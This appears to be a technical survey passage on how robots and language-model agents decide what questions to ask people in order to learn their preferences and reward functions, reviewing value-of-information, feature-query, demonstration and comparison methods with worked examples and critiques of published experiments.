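### Letting a language model estimate the value

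Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, developed a version that a language model can run during a conversation, without extra training. At each turn, the model:

1. gives a probability to each possible user need, such as each of 15 diseases;
2. proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no;
3. predicts how a user with each need would answer, which gives the probability of each answer;
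4. adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities of the needs again;
5. calculates the net value of each question, asks the best one if its net value is positive, and otherwise acts.

In the coffee example, Bayes' rule determined the new beliefs. Here the language model estimates them from scratch, so they may not be consistent with its earlier beliefs, and the proof that an answer can't have negative value no longer applies.

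Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 conditions from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three flights the user would prefer. Each flight had eight features, such as price and number of stops, and the user had a hidden reward function over them, much as in the coffee task. In the fourth, the agent shopped online for a product after the researchers had removed details such as size and color from the request.

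In the baselines, the model asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, was prompted to decide for itself, or asked until its stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers combined the animal and medical tasks into a mixed-stakes game, where each score covers ten animal games plus one diagnosis.

With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 in this game, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. It asked more questions about each animal (11.8 against 8.5) and identified more of them (76% against 59%). But an agent that always asked the maximum, 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis, scored 14.40. At such a low cost per question, deciding carefully when to stop gains little. At a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information agent beat every baseline, scoring 9.07 against 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. Its advantage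 is clearer in the flight task, where it earned the same reward (0.36) as an agent that always asked four questions, but asked an average of 1.5.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. It clearly lost in the mixed game with Gemini when the cost per question was high. At a cost of 0.10 it scored 1.38, while a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, though asking nothing would have scored 0. Their tables also show three narrow losses, one to the 14.40 above and two by 0.02 or less in the shopping task.

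The agent probably scored −0.96 because it overestimated what its questions were worth. An agent that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, provided its estimates are right. When the researchers checked the models' probabilities, they found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

Two conversations illustrate how the stakes affect when the agent stops asking questions. With questions costing 0.05, it stopped asking about an animal at 55% confidence because another question was no longer worth its cost. In the medical case, it kept asking past 90% confidence because the best question was still worth 0.70, and it went on to change a wrong diagnosis.

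The method Dong and colleagues call parameter-free doesn't require a search for a threshold, but someone still has to supply the rewards of 1 and 10, the cost per question, the maximum number of questions and the list of possible answers. These inputs can affect whether the agent asks. If the coffee arm's detour is worth 8 instead of 6, the value of a perfect answer falls from 2.8 to 1.4, and a question that costs 2 is no longer worth asking.

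These numbers at least mean something outside the program. A hospital can discuss how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a minute of a patient's time, but it has no obvious way to choose between thresholds of 70% and 90%. The penalty for asking is the weaker part, since the method applies the same penalty to every question and people find some questions much harder than others.

### When the feature itself needs a definition

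A user may care about a feature that people define differently, so the system can't yet measure it. In *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009) use the example of a "safe" car, which may mean one thing to a parent with small children and another to a young professional interested in high-performance cars. Their system asks "Do you consider this car safe?" about particular cars until it has learned enough of the user's definition to recommend a car.

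The minimax-regret method uses no probabilities. For each option, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most the user could lose by taking that option instead of the best one, given everything still unknown. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and stops asking when that regret is low enough. In the coffee task, the short path has a maximum regret of 26 and the detour has 4, so the arm chooses the detour. If a loss of 4 is acceptable, it does so without asking, however likely it is that the laptop doesn't matter.

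The system can often stop asking questions long before it knows the full definition. For example, the definition of safety doesn't affect which car to choose if every car that might count as safe is worse than the best car overall by more than safety is worth to the user. In simulations, the system needed about 5 questions when the feature was worth 5% of the maximum reward and about 25 when it was worth 50% to reduce regret by the same amount. A method that tried to learn the full definition needed from nearly 30 to more than 60.

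That system already knew how much the user valued everything, including safety. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) dropped this assumption, so the system also had to learn these weights by asking which of two products the user preferred. At each step, the paper's best strategy asked about whichever contributed more to the remaining regret, the weights or the definition.

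In 30 simulated runs with about 2,100 possible products, this strategy halved the maximum regret in around 12 questions. The actual loss fell to about 3% of its initial level after 10. The strategy usually began with comparisons and asked about the definition later. In a larger test, learning the whole definition first did significantly worse, but a strategy that merely favored questions about the definition did almost as well as the best one. So for features like safety, learning the whole definition before learning the reward wastes questions. The simulated users always answered correctly, and the questions were about what a feature meant, not whether it mattered.

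### The limits of looking one question ahead

The value calculations above treat each question as the last one before acting, which can make an agent miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the short path is worth −20 if either the laptop or the distance to the person matters, each with an independent chance of 0.3, and 10 if neither does. The detour is still worth 6. If the arm asks about the laptop and learns that it doesn't matter, the short path is worth only 1, so the arm still takes the detour. The same is true if it asks only about the distance to the person. Each question alone is therefore worth 0, and the arm asks neither.

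But if the answer about the laptop is no, the question about the person is worth 2.8, as in the original example. A no has a probability of 0.7, so a plan to ask about the laptop first, and about the person only after a no, is worth 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96. If each question costs 0.5, the plan's expected cost is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. This is less than 1.96, so the robot should ask about the laptop even though that question has no value by itself.

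*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) avoids this mistake by treating the whole series of questions as one planning problem. Solving it exactly is rarely practical, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes choosing one question at a time as the common alternative. This alternative doesn't always do much worse. In 2010 simulations by Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, their best strategy did better than choosing the single question with the greatest guaranteed reduction in regret, and took half a second per question instead of a minute.

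Looking ahead is harder still when the agent can ask at any point during a task. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) studies a simulated car that can ask its user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and overtaking. At each step, the car estimates how much the answer would improve the rest of the drive, and it asks when that estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, not by measuring the burden on the user.

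A study with 22 people compared this car with one that asked when it was uncertain and one that asked at random. For asking at important moments, people rated it 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the uncertainty-based car and 4.2 for the random one. Among people who cared most about speed, its average speed differed from what they wanted by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% and 11.3% for the other two. It asked 8.2 questions on average and never repeated one at the next step, while the uncertainty-based car asked 10.3 and repeated 8.5 of them.

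Myers and colleagues identify two opposite errors in their estimate. It assumes the car will ask no more questions during the drive, which undervalues plans that depend on later answers. It also scores each action as if the car will know the user's preferences from then on, which overvalues acting without an answer. The researchers suggest these errors may partly cancel, because the car will probably ask again where the preferences matter. They also assume the user answers immediately, but on a busy highway the gap for overtaking may close before the answer comes.

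## Simulations that ask which feature explains a preference

The value of a feature query depends partly on what else the robot could have asked. That value is hard to measure with real people because nobody knows their true weights. In a simulation, researchers choose the weights, write a program that answers questions according to them, and check how quickly the learner finds them. Many of these simulations add a feature query to a comparison, so after the simulated person picks one of two behaviors, the robot asks which feature made the difference.

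In principle, asking which feature explains a preference can provide more information than the comparison itself. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit. Naming one of seven features can add log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. To single out one of 1,000 possible sets of weights, a robot needs at least ten comparisons, since nine can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512. If the person also names a feature each time, each question has 14 possible replies, so three questions could be enough (14³ = 2,744). A reply provides the full log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, only if all 14 replies are equally likely beforehand and the person's weights completely determine the reply.

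### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tested this idea on a simulated car that learns how its owner wants it to drive. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features: closeness to the center of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right lane, and not reversing. The car shows two ways of driving through the same traffic and asks which the owner prefers. A "rich query" also asks which feature was most responsible for that preference.

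The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(feature named) = exp(β × weight × size of the difference) ÷ sum of the same expression over all features

This β can differ from the same person's β for comparisons. Suppose there are only three features and β is 2.5.

| Feature | Weight | Difference between paths | Weight × difference | Chance of being named |
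|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to other cars | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Closeness to lane center | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Speed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The owner cares most about distance to other cars but names it only one time in ten, because the two paths keep almost the same distance. A robot that assumed the named feature was the most important one would usually be wrong. The formula avoids this mistake by accounting for how much the paths differ. Even someone who knew these weights would still have 1.15 bits of uncertainty about which feature the owner will name, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three features.

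In the coffee task, the person's choice of path B raised the robot's belief in the laptop-first weights from 50% to 82%. If the person also says that the laptop was the main reason, the belief rises to 96%. This calculation uses a β of 5 for both answers. It multiplies their probabilities because Basu and colleagues treat the answers as independent once the weights are known. Under this assumption, someone can pick the wrong path by mistake and still name the right feature.

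The published formula goes wrong when a weight is negative, because it ignores the sign of the difference but keeps the sign of the weight. Suppose the three weights are −2, 1 and 0.5 and every difference is 1. The feature with weight −2 contributes most to the preference, yet the formula gives it a 0.04% chance of being named. When the researchers estimated β from people's answers, they used a version that ignores both signs, which would make that chance 90%. They probably intended this version throughout, but it is unclear which one the simulations used. The choice could matter, since most owners would presumably give closeness to the edge of the road a negative weight.

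### Results with perfect and noisy users

The car chose its questions from a pool of 7,000, which the researchers had generated from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. It looked for the question with the largest expected "volume removed", a measure of how much of its current belief an answer would rule out. This works out as

expected volume removed = 1 − sum of (probability of each answer)²

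where the probabilities are averages over the weights the car still considers possible. If the car is certain of the answer, the score is 0. If all 14 answers are equally likely, it is 13/14, or about 0.93.

Basu and colleagues simulated owners with 20 different true rewards, who answered up to 40 questions. When the owners made no mistakes, rich queries beat plain comparisons on all four measures of accuracy. The result was statistically clearest for the probability assigned to the true weights (F = 374), and less clear for regret, the reward lost by driving according to the best estimate of the weights (F = 10), and for how closely that estimate matched the true weights (F = 5). The evidence that giving reasons raised the probability of the true weights is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved the car's driving.

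The experiment used equal numbers of rich queries and comparisons, although a rich query takes two answers. Twenty rich queries therefore take as many answers as 40 comparisons. By the ceilings above, the rich queries could still provide more information, up to 76 bits compared with 40 for the comparisons.

For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated people's error rates in a small pilot. To their surprise, people answered the comparisons more consistently when these came with a feature query (average β of 5.65, versus 1.6 without one). One likely reason is that the rich-query method picked pairs of paths that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

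A robot can get that benefit without asking for reasons. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) limits comparisons to pairs that differ in at most two features, because such pairs may be easier to judge. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tries a question cost that is lowest when one feature differs much more than the others.

With noisy owners, rich queries again did better on all four measures, across 100 runs for each true reward. The comparisons had a β of 5 under one method and 2 under the other. Read literally, the paper's labels assign the 2 to rich queries, but the pilot suggests they had the 5. If so, part of their advantage came from easier comparisons that the researchers built into the simulation.

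Another experiment avoids this problem by making every comparison answer perfect and varying only the reliability of the feature answers. The car assumed a β of 2.5 throughout. When owners named features at random, the car learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone, so random answers made the extra question useless but did little other harm. As the feature answers improved, the car's performance approached the level it reached with owners who answered perfectly.

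### Why "I don't know" helped and planning for it hurt

Basu and colleagues also let the simulated owners skip the feature query when no feature stood out, meaning that each of the seven features' chance of being named was within 0.066 of one seventh. After a skip, the car learned from the comparison alone. In another version, it also accounted for likely skips when choosing questions. The results are for one true reward after 40 questions, averaged over 100 runs.

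| Version | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of similar weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Owner may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 (0.9 elsewhere in the paper) |
| Owner may skip and the car plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping may have helped because it removes the answers closest to random. But a learner with an accurate model of the noise should do no worse, on average, if it also receives those answers, so the improvement may be specific to this one reward.

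Planning for skips should also have helped, but the researchers suspected it interacted badly with volume removal. A theorem in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* may explain why. It proves that a question offering two identical paths gets the highest possible volume-removal score because the answers are equally likely, even though they reveal nothing.

Planning for skips rules out that question, because the owner would skip the feature part and the question's score would fall from 0.93 to 0.5. But suppose every plausible set of weights gives one feature a 22% chance of being named and each of the other six 13%. The owner won't skip, because 22% is just above the limit of about 21%. The question scores 0.925, yet its answer reveals nothing about the weights. Planning for skips may therefore have led the car to ask questions that owners could only just answer,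 and to treat nearly random replies as evidence. This explanation is untested. Repeating the experiment with information gain, which gives such a question a score of zero, would test it.

In simulations of four other tasks, choosing comparisons by information gain did lead to faster learning than volume removal. Basu and colleagues' car discards an "I don't know", although that answer is evidence that no feature stood out. In the other simulations, people could call two paths "about equal", and the robot updated its belief from that answer. Under the model's settings, people give this answer 46% of the time when the paths are equally good and 22% when one is better by 2 units of reward. Offering this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

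### Treating silence as an answer

A person who gives one reason for a choice may also be implying that nothing else mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a learner that makes this inference. In their main task, the learner finds out which mushrooms a forager likes by asking which of two mushrooms is better, which one has the better color, size and so on, and which features mattered to the choice.

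The answers about single features show which values the person likes, while the choice between whole mushrooms shows how the features trade off. The learner trains on both by minimizing a joint loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the person's actual answers:

loss = (1 − m) × loss on whole mushrooms + m × loss on single features

The researchers tried different values of m and found that 0.5, which weights the two parts equally, consistently worked best.

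The learner then creates extra training data from the features the person didn't mention. Suppose mushroom A has feature values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2). The person prefers A and mentions only the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison. The learner swaps the values of the second feature and adds a new example in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer allows up to 31 such swaps.

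In a weighted sum, the original choice means that −10w₁ − w₂ is positive, and the swapped choice means that −10w₁ + w₂ is positive. Both can be true only if w₂ is less than ten times w₁ in magnitude. One swap therefore limits how large the unmentioned weight can be, without setting it to zero. Peng and colleagues chose this version because it is cautious. They could instead have tried every possible value of the second feature, but that would assume the feature never matters.

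The mushroom simulations used six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. The full method needed fewer pairs of mushrooms to learn an accurate reward than comparisons alone. Removing either the single-feature questions or the swaps made it slightly worse. The benefit was largest when only one feature mattered, because there were then more irrelevant features to swap.

A flight-booking task had eight features and 20 reward functions. The researchers paired the reward functions with descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study, and GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The full method again learned faster than comparisons alone, even though the descriptions were messy.

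As in Basu and colleagues' simulations, the results count pairs rather than answers, though with six features each pair takes seven choices and a description. None of the baselines was a learner that simply assumes few features matter. In Oswal and colleagues' analysis of article recommendations, that assumption alone considerably reduced the predicted loss without extra answers.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the baseline can matter. The researchers trained a simulated off-road robot on 350 comparisons that people had labelled with reasons such as "safe clearance". They also tried regularization, which here means penalizing rewards that are very large or change abruptly along a path. Three annotators then judged the resulting behavior without knowing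 which method had produced it.

| Training | Preference rate, weaker learned reward | Preference rate, stronger learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 33% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Comparisons and regularization | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons to comparisons greatly improved these ratings, but adding regularization instead improved them at least as much and requires no extra input. Once the researchers had added regularization, the reasons did not improve the ratings further.

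A feature that a person doesn't mention may still matter to them. They may think it too obvious to mention, or it may have made little difference to this particular choice. They may also have forgotten it, which was already a problem with demonstrations. If someone overlooks the laptop when explaining a choice between two coffee paths, the swaps create examples in which they would accept a path closer to it. Suppose people mention a feature 60% of the time when it matters and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the AI initially gives the laptop a 50% chance of mattering, silence should lower that to 31%, which is still high enough to justify a relevance test in the previous section's value-of-information example.

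Peng and colleagues point out that this approach also fails when a preference can't be divided into features. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, color or bounciness. Swapping features can also be difficult in practice, since there is no simple way to exchange the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

### Choosing between kinds of question

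A robot that can ask for both demonstrations and comparisons also has to decide which to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations gave a lot of information at first but soon added little, while comparisons gave more in the end but took longer. This suggests starting with demonstrations, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a proof that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. If the person chooses what to demonstrate, a demonstration gives the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose a better comparison after seeing it.

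The argument is conclusive for a single comparison but not for a series, because the robot looks only one question ahead. The simulations are therefore useful evidence. In four tasks, with 100 random rewards each, giving the robot one perfect demonstration before 15 comparisons consistently produced slightly better results than giving it afterwards.

Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference. A simulated car learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone. The same combination matched 35 comparisons for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. But three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, because good demonstrations were hard to give and the poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights. Merker and colleagues make a similar point about underspecified features. A robot that starts from flawed demonstrations has to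 use its early comparisons to correct what it learned from them.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose among four kinds of feedback as it learns: demonstrations, corrections to a path, comparisons, and a yes or no to a path. For each kind, the robot finds the question with the largest expected information gain. It then divides that gain by the logarithm of the question's penalty and asks the question with the highest result. The paper sets the penalties at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes or no.

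Because of the logarithm, a demonstration has to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a yes-or-no answer, although it takes four times as much effort. This ratio also depends on the units of effort. If the effort values were 200 and 50, the ratio would fall to 1.4, although the relative effort is the same. Dividing by the effort itself would avoid both problems.

When Fitzgerald and colleagues ignored costs, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In one task without demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. With costs included, it asked more yes-or-no questions. On average across tasks, this method learned better than any single kind of feedback and better than a fixed plan of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when the robot always had to ask from the same starting position, since repeated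 demonstrations would be nearly identical. However, the fixed plan chose its comparisons by volume removal, which may explain part of its disadvantage, rather than the order of feedback.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also account for the chance that the person will answer. Their robot first picks the situations where it most needs feedback about unsafe side effects, then chooses the feedback format. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline that weighs asking for a preference against asking the person to teach a skill. This baseline required tuning a scale factor to make costs comparable with information.

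Fitzgerald and colleagues' four options don't include feature queries. An earlier paper by Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, compared fixed rules with decision-theoretic methods for choosing between questions about features and questions about examples, but its learner was solving classification problems rather than inferring a reward.

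### What a simulated person already knows

Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulated teacher always gives the best answer it can find, but a real person's errors probably depend on the kind of question. A poor demonstration may still be roughly right, while a mistaken yes gives the robot the opposite of what the person meant. The simulated teacher's answers also take no time or effort, so 20 and 5 are assumed values for a person's time and effort that can't be checked in the simulation.

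A simulated person has further advantages over a real one in answering a feature query. The program has direct access to its own weights and to the exact value of every feature. It can't misunderstand a feature's name, and the true reason for its preference is always on the robot's list. A real person watching the car might dislike how suddenly it brakes, which is not one of the seven features, and have to settle for "speed".

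Basu and colleagues varied how often their simulated owners named the wrong feature, but the mistakes were random. People may make consistent mistakes, which do more harm. Suppose someone holds the person-first weights in the coffee task but always names the laptop, because that is where they were looking. With a β of 5, comparisons between paths A and B alone would lead the robot to the right weights. But each time the person names the laptop, the odds shift by a factor of about 5 towards the laptop-first weights. This shift outweighs what the robot learns from the comparisons, and after ten such questions the odds would typically be about 40 to 1 in favor of the wrong weights.

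## Simulations that find a poorly taught feature and ask about it

A learner that chooses questions by its own uncertainty can fail to ask about a feature because it is confident for a bad reason. If someone gives ten demonstrations without considering the laptop, a standard learner concludes that the laptop hardly matters and is unlikely to ask about it. Merker and colleagues designed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) to catch this mistake. Their robot first identifies which features the demonstrations taught poorly, then asks about them.

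### Finding the neglected feature

People who care about a feature and attend to it tend to keep it steady. ASQ therefore computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. If the cup's tilt hardly changes while the distance to the laptop ranges from 5 to 70 centimetres, the distance is more likely to be the poorly taught feature.

A raw variance is hard to interpret, because features have different scales and even a careful person will pass the laptop at different distances when the cup starts in different places. The researchers therefore work out in advance what attention and neglect look like for each feature:

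1. They simulate a demonstrator for every combination of features a person might attend to, with a β of 80 on those features and 0 on the rest. Four features give 16 demonstrators.
2. Each demonstrator performs the task 20 times.
3. A program draws 10 of the 20 at random, computes each feature's variance, and repeats this 500 times.
4. For each feature, it fits one curve to the variances from demonstrators who attended to it and another to the variances from those who didn't.

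The robot then checks which curve better fits each variance in the real demonstrations. The numbers below are illustrative, and the last column assumes even odds beforehand.

| Feature | Likelihood if attended to | Likelihood if neglected | Chance of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 0.80 | 0.10 | 11% |
| Height above table | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Distance to laptop | 0.05 | 0.50 | 91% |
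| Distance to person | 0.40 | 0.30 | 43% |

ASQ scores every possible set of neglected features by multiplying one likelihood per feature, then picks the set with the highest score. Here that set is the laptop alone, which scores 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.096. The laptop and the person together score 0.072. But the laptop alone has only a 35% probability of being exactly right, and there is a 43% chance that the demonstrator neglected the distance to the person too. ASQ ignores that possibility once it has picked a set, whereas a robot that calculated the value of information might find a second question worthwhile.

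A feature's values can stay steady even when the person didn't teach it carefully. If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table, its distance from the hand would barely change, even if the person paid no attention to it. A robot that had calibrated its curves with the laptop in the middle would conclude that the person had controlled this distance well. If it had calibrated them with the laptop at the edge, the two curves would nearly coincide and the robot could learn nothing from the variance. Merker and colleagues list poor coverage as a cause of underspecification, but variance alone is a weak way to detect it.

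The method also assumes that the variances are independent. This assumption fails when the laptop is right in front of the person, because someone who pays attention only to the laptop still keeps a steady distance from both.

### Learning from the new demonstrations

After it picks the laptop, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks the person to show the task again with that in mind. It doesn't ask whether the distance matters. Merker and colleagues suggest asking that first, which would spare anyone who doesn't care about the distance the extra demonstrations. Without that question, the robot has to infer indifference from the new demonstrations. If the distances still vary widely when the person is thinking about the laptop, the feature's weight is probably close to zero.

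This inference requires the robot to treat old and new demonstrations differently. Suppose ten old demonstrations keep an average of 0.35 metres from the laptop, and five new ones keep 0.6. A learner that pools them aims for the average, 0.43 metres, because the careless old demonstrations outnumber the careful new ones. ASQ gives the old demonstrations a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else, and does the reverse for the new ones. The new demonstrations then largely determine the laptop's weight, and the old ones determine the other features' weights.

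Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The simulated person ignored one or two of the four relevant features in 10 initial demonstrations and then gave up to five more, each focused on whatever the robot had asked about. The researchers scored each learned reward by computing how good its 20 highest-ranked test paths were under the true reward. They ran everything with five random seeds.

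The simulations compared ASQ with several other methods, including one that asked about randomly chosen features each time, one that picked features at random once and kept to them, and an "oracle" that always knew which features the person had ignored. When the person had ignored a single feature, ASQ beat both random methods, whichever feature it was, and came close to the oracle. It also beat the random methods when the person had ignored two features, though the margin depended on the pair. When the researchers added four irrelevant features (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), a language model removed them before the variance test, and ASQ matched or beat the random methods throughout.

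ASQ also asked about height, even though the robot already chose good paths after learning from demonstrations that neglected it. A variance test detects that a weight is unclear but doesn't check whether a better estimate would change the robot's path.

These results show that the method works when people behave as it assumes. The simulated person either attended to a feature throughout or ignored it completely, just like the demonstrators behind the reference curves. Someone who paid partial attention to the laptop would fall between the two curves. The competing methods were also fairly weak, since with four features a random guess finds a single neglected one only a quarter of the time. None of the simulations included a method that asks the person to try again and be careful about everything. Merker and colleagues made that comparison only in a study with 12 people.

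### Asking for comparisons instead

With ASQ, the robot asks for more demonstrations from someone who has already had trouble giving them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep ASQ's diagnostic step, but the robot generates two paths and the person only has to choose between them.

The new method mainly changes the robot's belief before its first comparison. A standard learner starts with what it learned from the demonstrations, including any mistakes. The new method summarizes that belief as a bell curve over the weights and then edits it. In this illustration, the demonstrator neglected the distance to the person and happened to keep the cup away from an apple.

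| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | Well taught | 0.5, fairly sure | 0.5, fairly sure |
| Distance to person | Underspecified | 0.0, fairly sure | Anything within the allowed range |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.2, fairly sure | Close to 0 |

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain, as usual. Since most of its remaining uncertainty is about the person, it tends to offer paths that differ in their distance from the person, without needing a special rule to do so.

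The researchers tested this in the coffee scene and in a second scene, where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The researchers ran 20 configurations, each with one or two neglected features, and used five seeds for each. On average, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

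A variant that pulled only the irrelevant weights towards zero produced part of this gain, so much of the rest seems to come from erasing what the demonstrations wrongly taught about the neglected features. Another variant kept the original belief but chose comparisons that would be informative about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the edited version, so asking about the right feature was not enough while the robot still held a mistaken belief about it. Using the bell curve without the edits did slightly worse than the standard method.

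If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards a good estimate and starts that weight at an average of zero. This happened with height in the coffee scene, and the robot chose worse paths until the comparisons had replaced the lost information. The robot does not revise its diagnosis as answers come in. Merker and colleagues leave such revision for future work.

### When attention is too narrow

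The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it when comparing paths. In the simulations, the simulated person then judged the paths by the neglected features alone. When one feature was neglected, performance rose over the first few comparisons and then fell.

This happens because the person's answers no longer show how the neglected feature trades off against the others. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Suppose all four true weights are 0.5. If answers about the laptop alone raise its weight to 0.8, the squares of the other three can total only 0.36, which leaves at most 0.35 for each if they are equal. The robot now weights the laptop more than twice as heavily as the person, although nobody has told it to, and it will tilt the cup or pass close to the person to gain a little more distance from the laptop.

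With two neglected features, the instruction made little difference, perhaps because the answers still showed how the two trade off against each other. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the person to consider more features as the unclear weights become clearer. Their simulated person followed the instruction exactly, which real people may not do. In their study with 12 people, the instruction improved the learned reward after ten comparisons.

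A real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat, using rewards learned in a simulated version of the room. After demonstrations that neglected the cat, the knife still passed much closer to it with ten standard comparisons than with the edited belief. Another weakness was that the person and the robot could agree that distance to the stove mattered but mean different distances. The robot measured from the center of the cooktop, so its hand could pass near the stove's edge while the feature still registered a comfortable distance.

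### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

All of this assumes that the neglected feature is on the robot's list. When it isn't, as with the stack of papers on the coffee table, the person has to supply the feature as well as its weight. In a method that Bobu and colleagues developed in 2021 and extended in 2022, the person first teaches the feature, and the robot then learns the reward.

They do so with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the robot's hand directly over it and then moves the hand away until the distance feels comfortable. The person doesn't have to put a number on any position, because the robot assumes only that the feature is strongest at the start and weakens along the way. A small neural network learns to give each position a value, f, that fits this order:

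P(position 1 has more of the feature than position 2) = exp(f₁) ÷ (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂))

This applies the choice model for comparisons to a feature instead of a reward. A trace of 31 positions, the average length in one of the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650. The network also learns to give all the starting points similar values, and to do the same for all the end points.

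The robot can ask for traces in the middle of a task:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β from the push.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot's existing features explain the push and it adjusts their weights.
3. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for traces of the missing feature and adds that feature with a weight of zero.
4. It then goes back to the original push, which it can now interpret, and updates the weights.

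In tests on a real robot arm, someone familiar with the method could teach distance from a laptop or height with four traces. A more complicated feature, which penalized passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

Bobu and colleagues then compared their feature-first method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Both methods started with the cup's angle and one relevant feature but lacked a second relevant feature. The feature-first method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations, even though a demonstration contained about twice as many positions as a trace.

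Twelve people new to the method, all with technical backgrounds, also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot was missing only one feature and learned it this way, its reward was still better than the rival method's, even though the rival was trained on an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When all the features in the reward were taught this way, the result was not reliably better. Errors in several features probably add up, and moving an arm in three dimensions with a mouse is awkward, so this experiment can't show how much of the weaker result came from the method and how much from the interface.

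The researchers made the task easier than it would be in a home. They told people which feature to teach, so nobody had to work out what the robot was missing. The network also learned poorly from positions and orientations together, and the researchers gave it only one or the other, which meant deciding in advance which measurements were relevant.

Providing ten traces takes a person much more effort than answering yes or no. Asking for traces makes most sense when the robot will use the feature again, since it can then learn how much weight each new person gives it from a few corrections.

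### Letting a language model supply the features

A language model might spare people this work, because it has already learned that coffee damages laptops. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to look for the missing feature. The program gives GPT-4o a person's demonstration and the best path under the robot's current reward, and prompts it to name the single feature that explains the difference. GPT-4o then writes code to measure that feature, and the robot learns new weights from the demonstrations. The cycle repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the person's.

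The researchers compared this with giving the model a description of the task and the scene and asking for all the relevant features at once. These are the results for a simulated coffee arm after the relevant object had moved, scored from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best.

| Missing feature | Contrast with a demonstration | Features from description | Features and weights from description | Random path |
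|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Cup angle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

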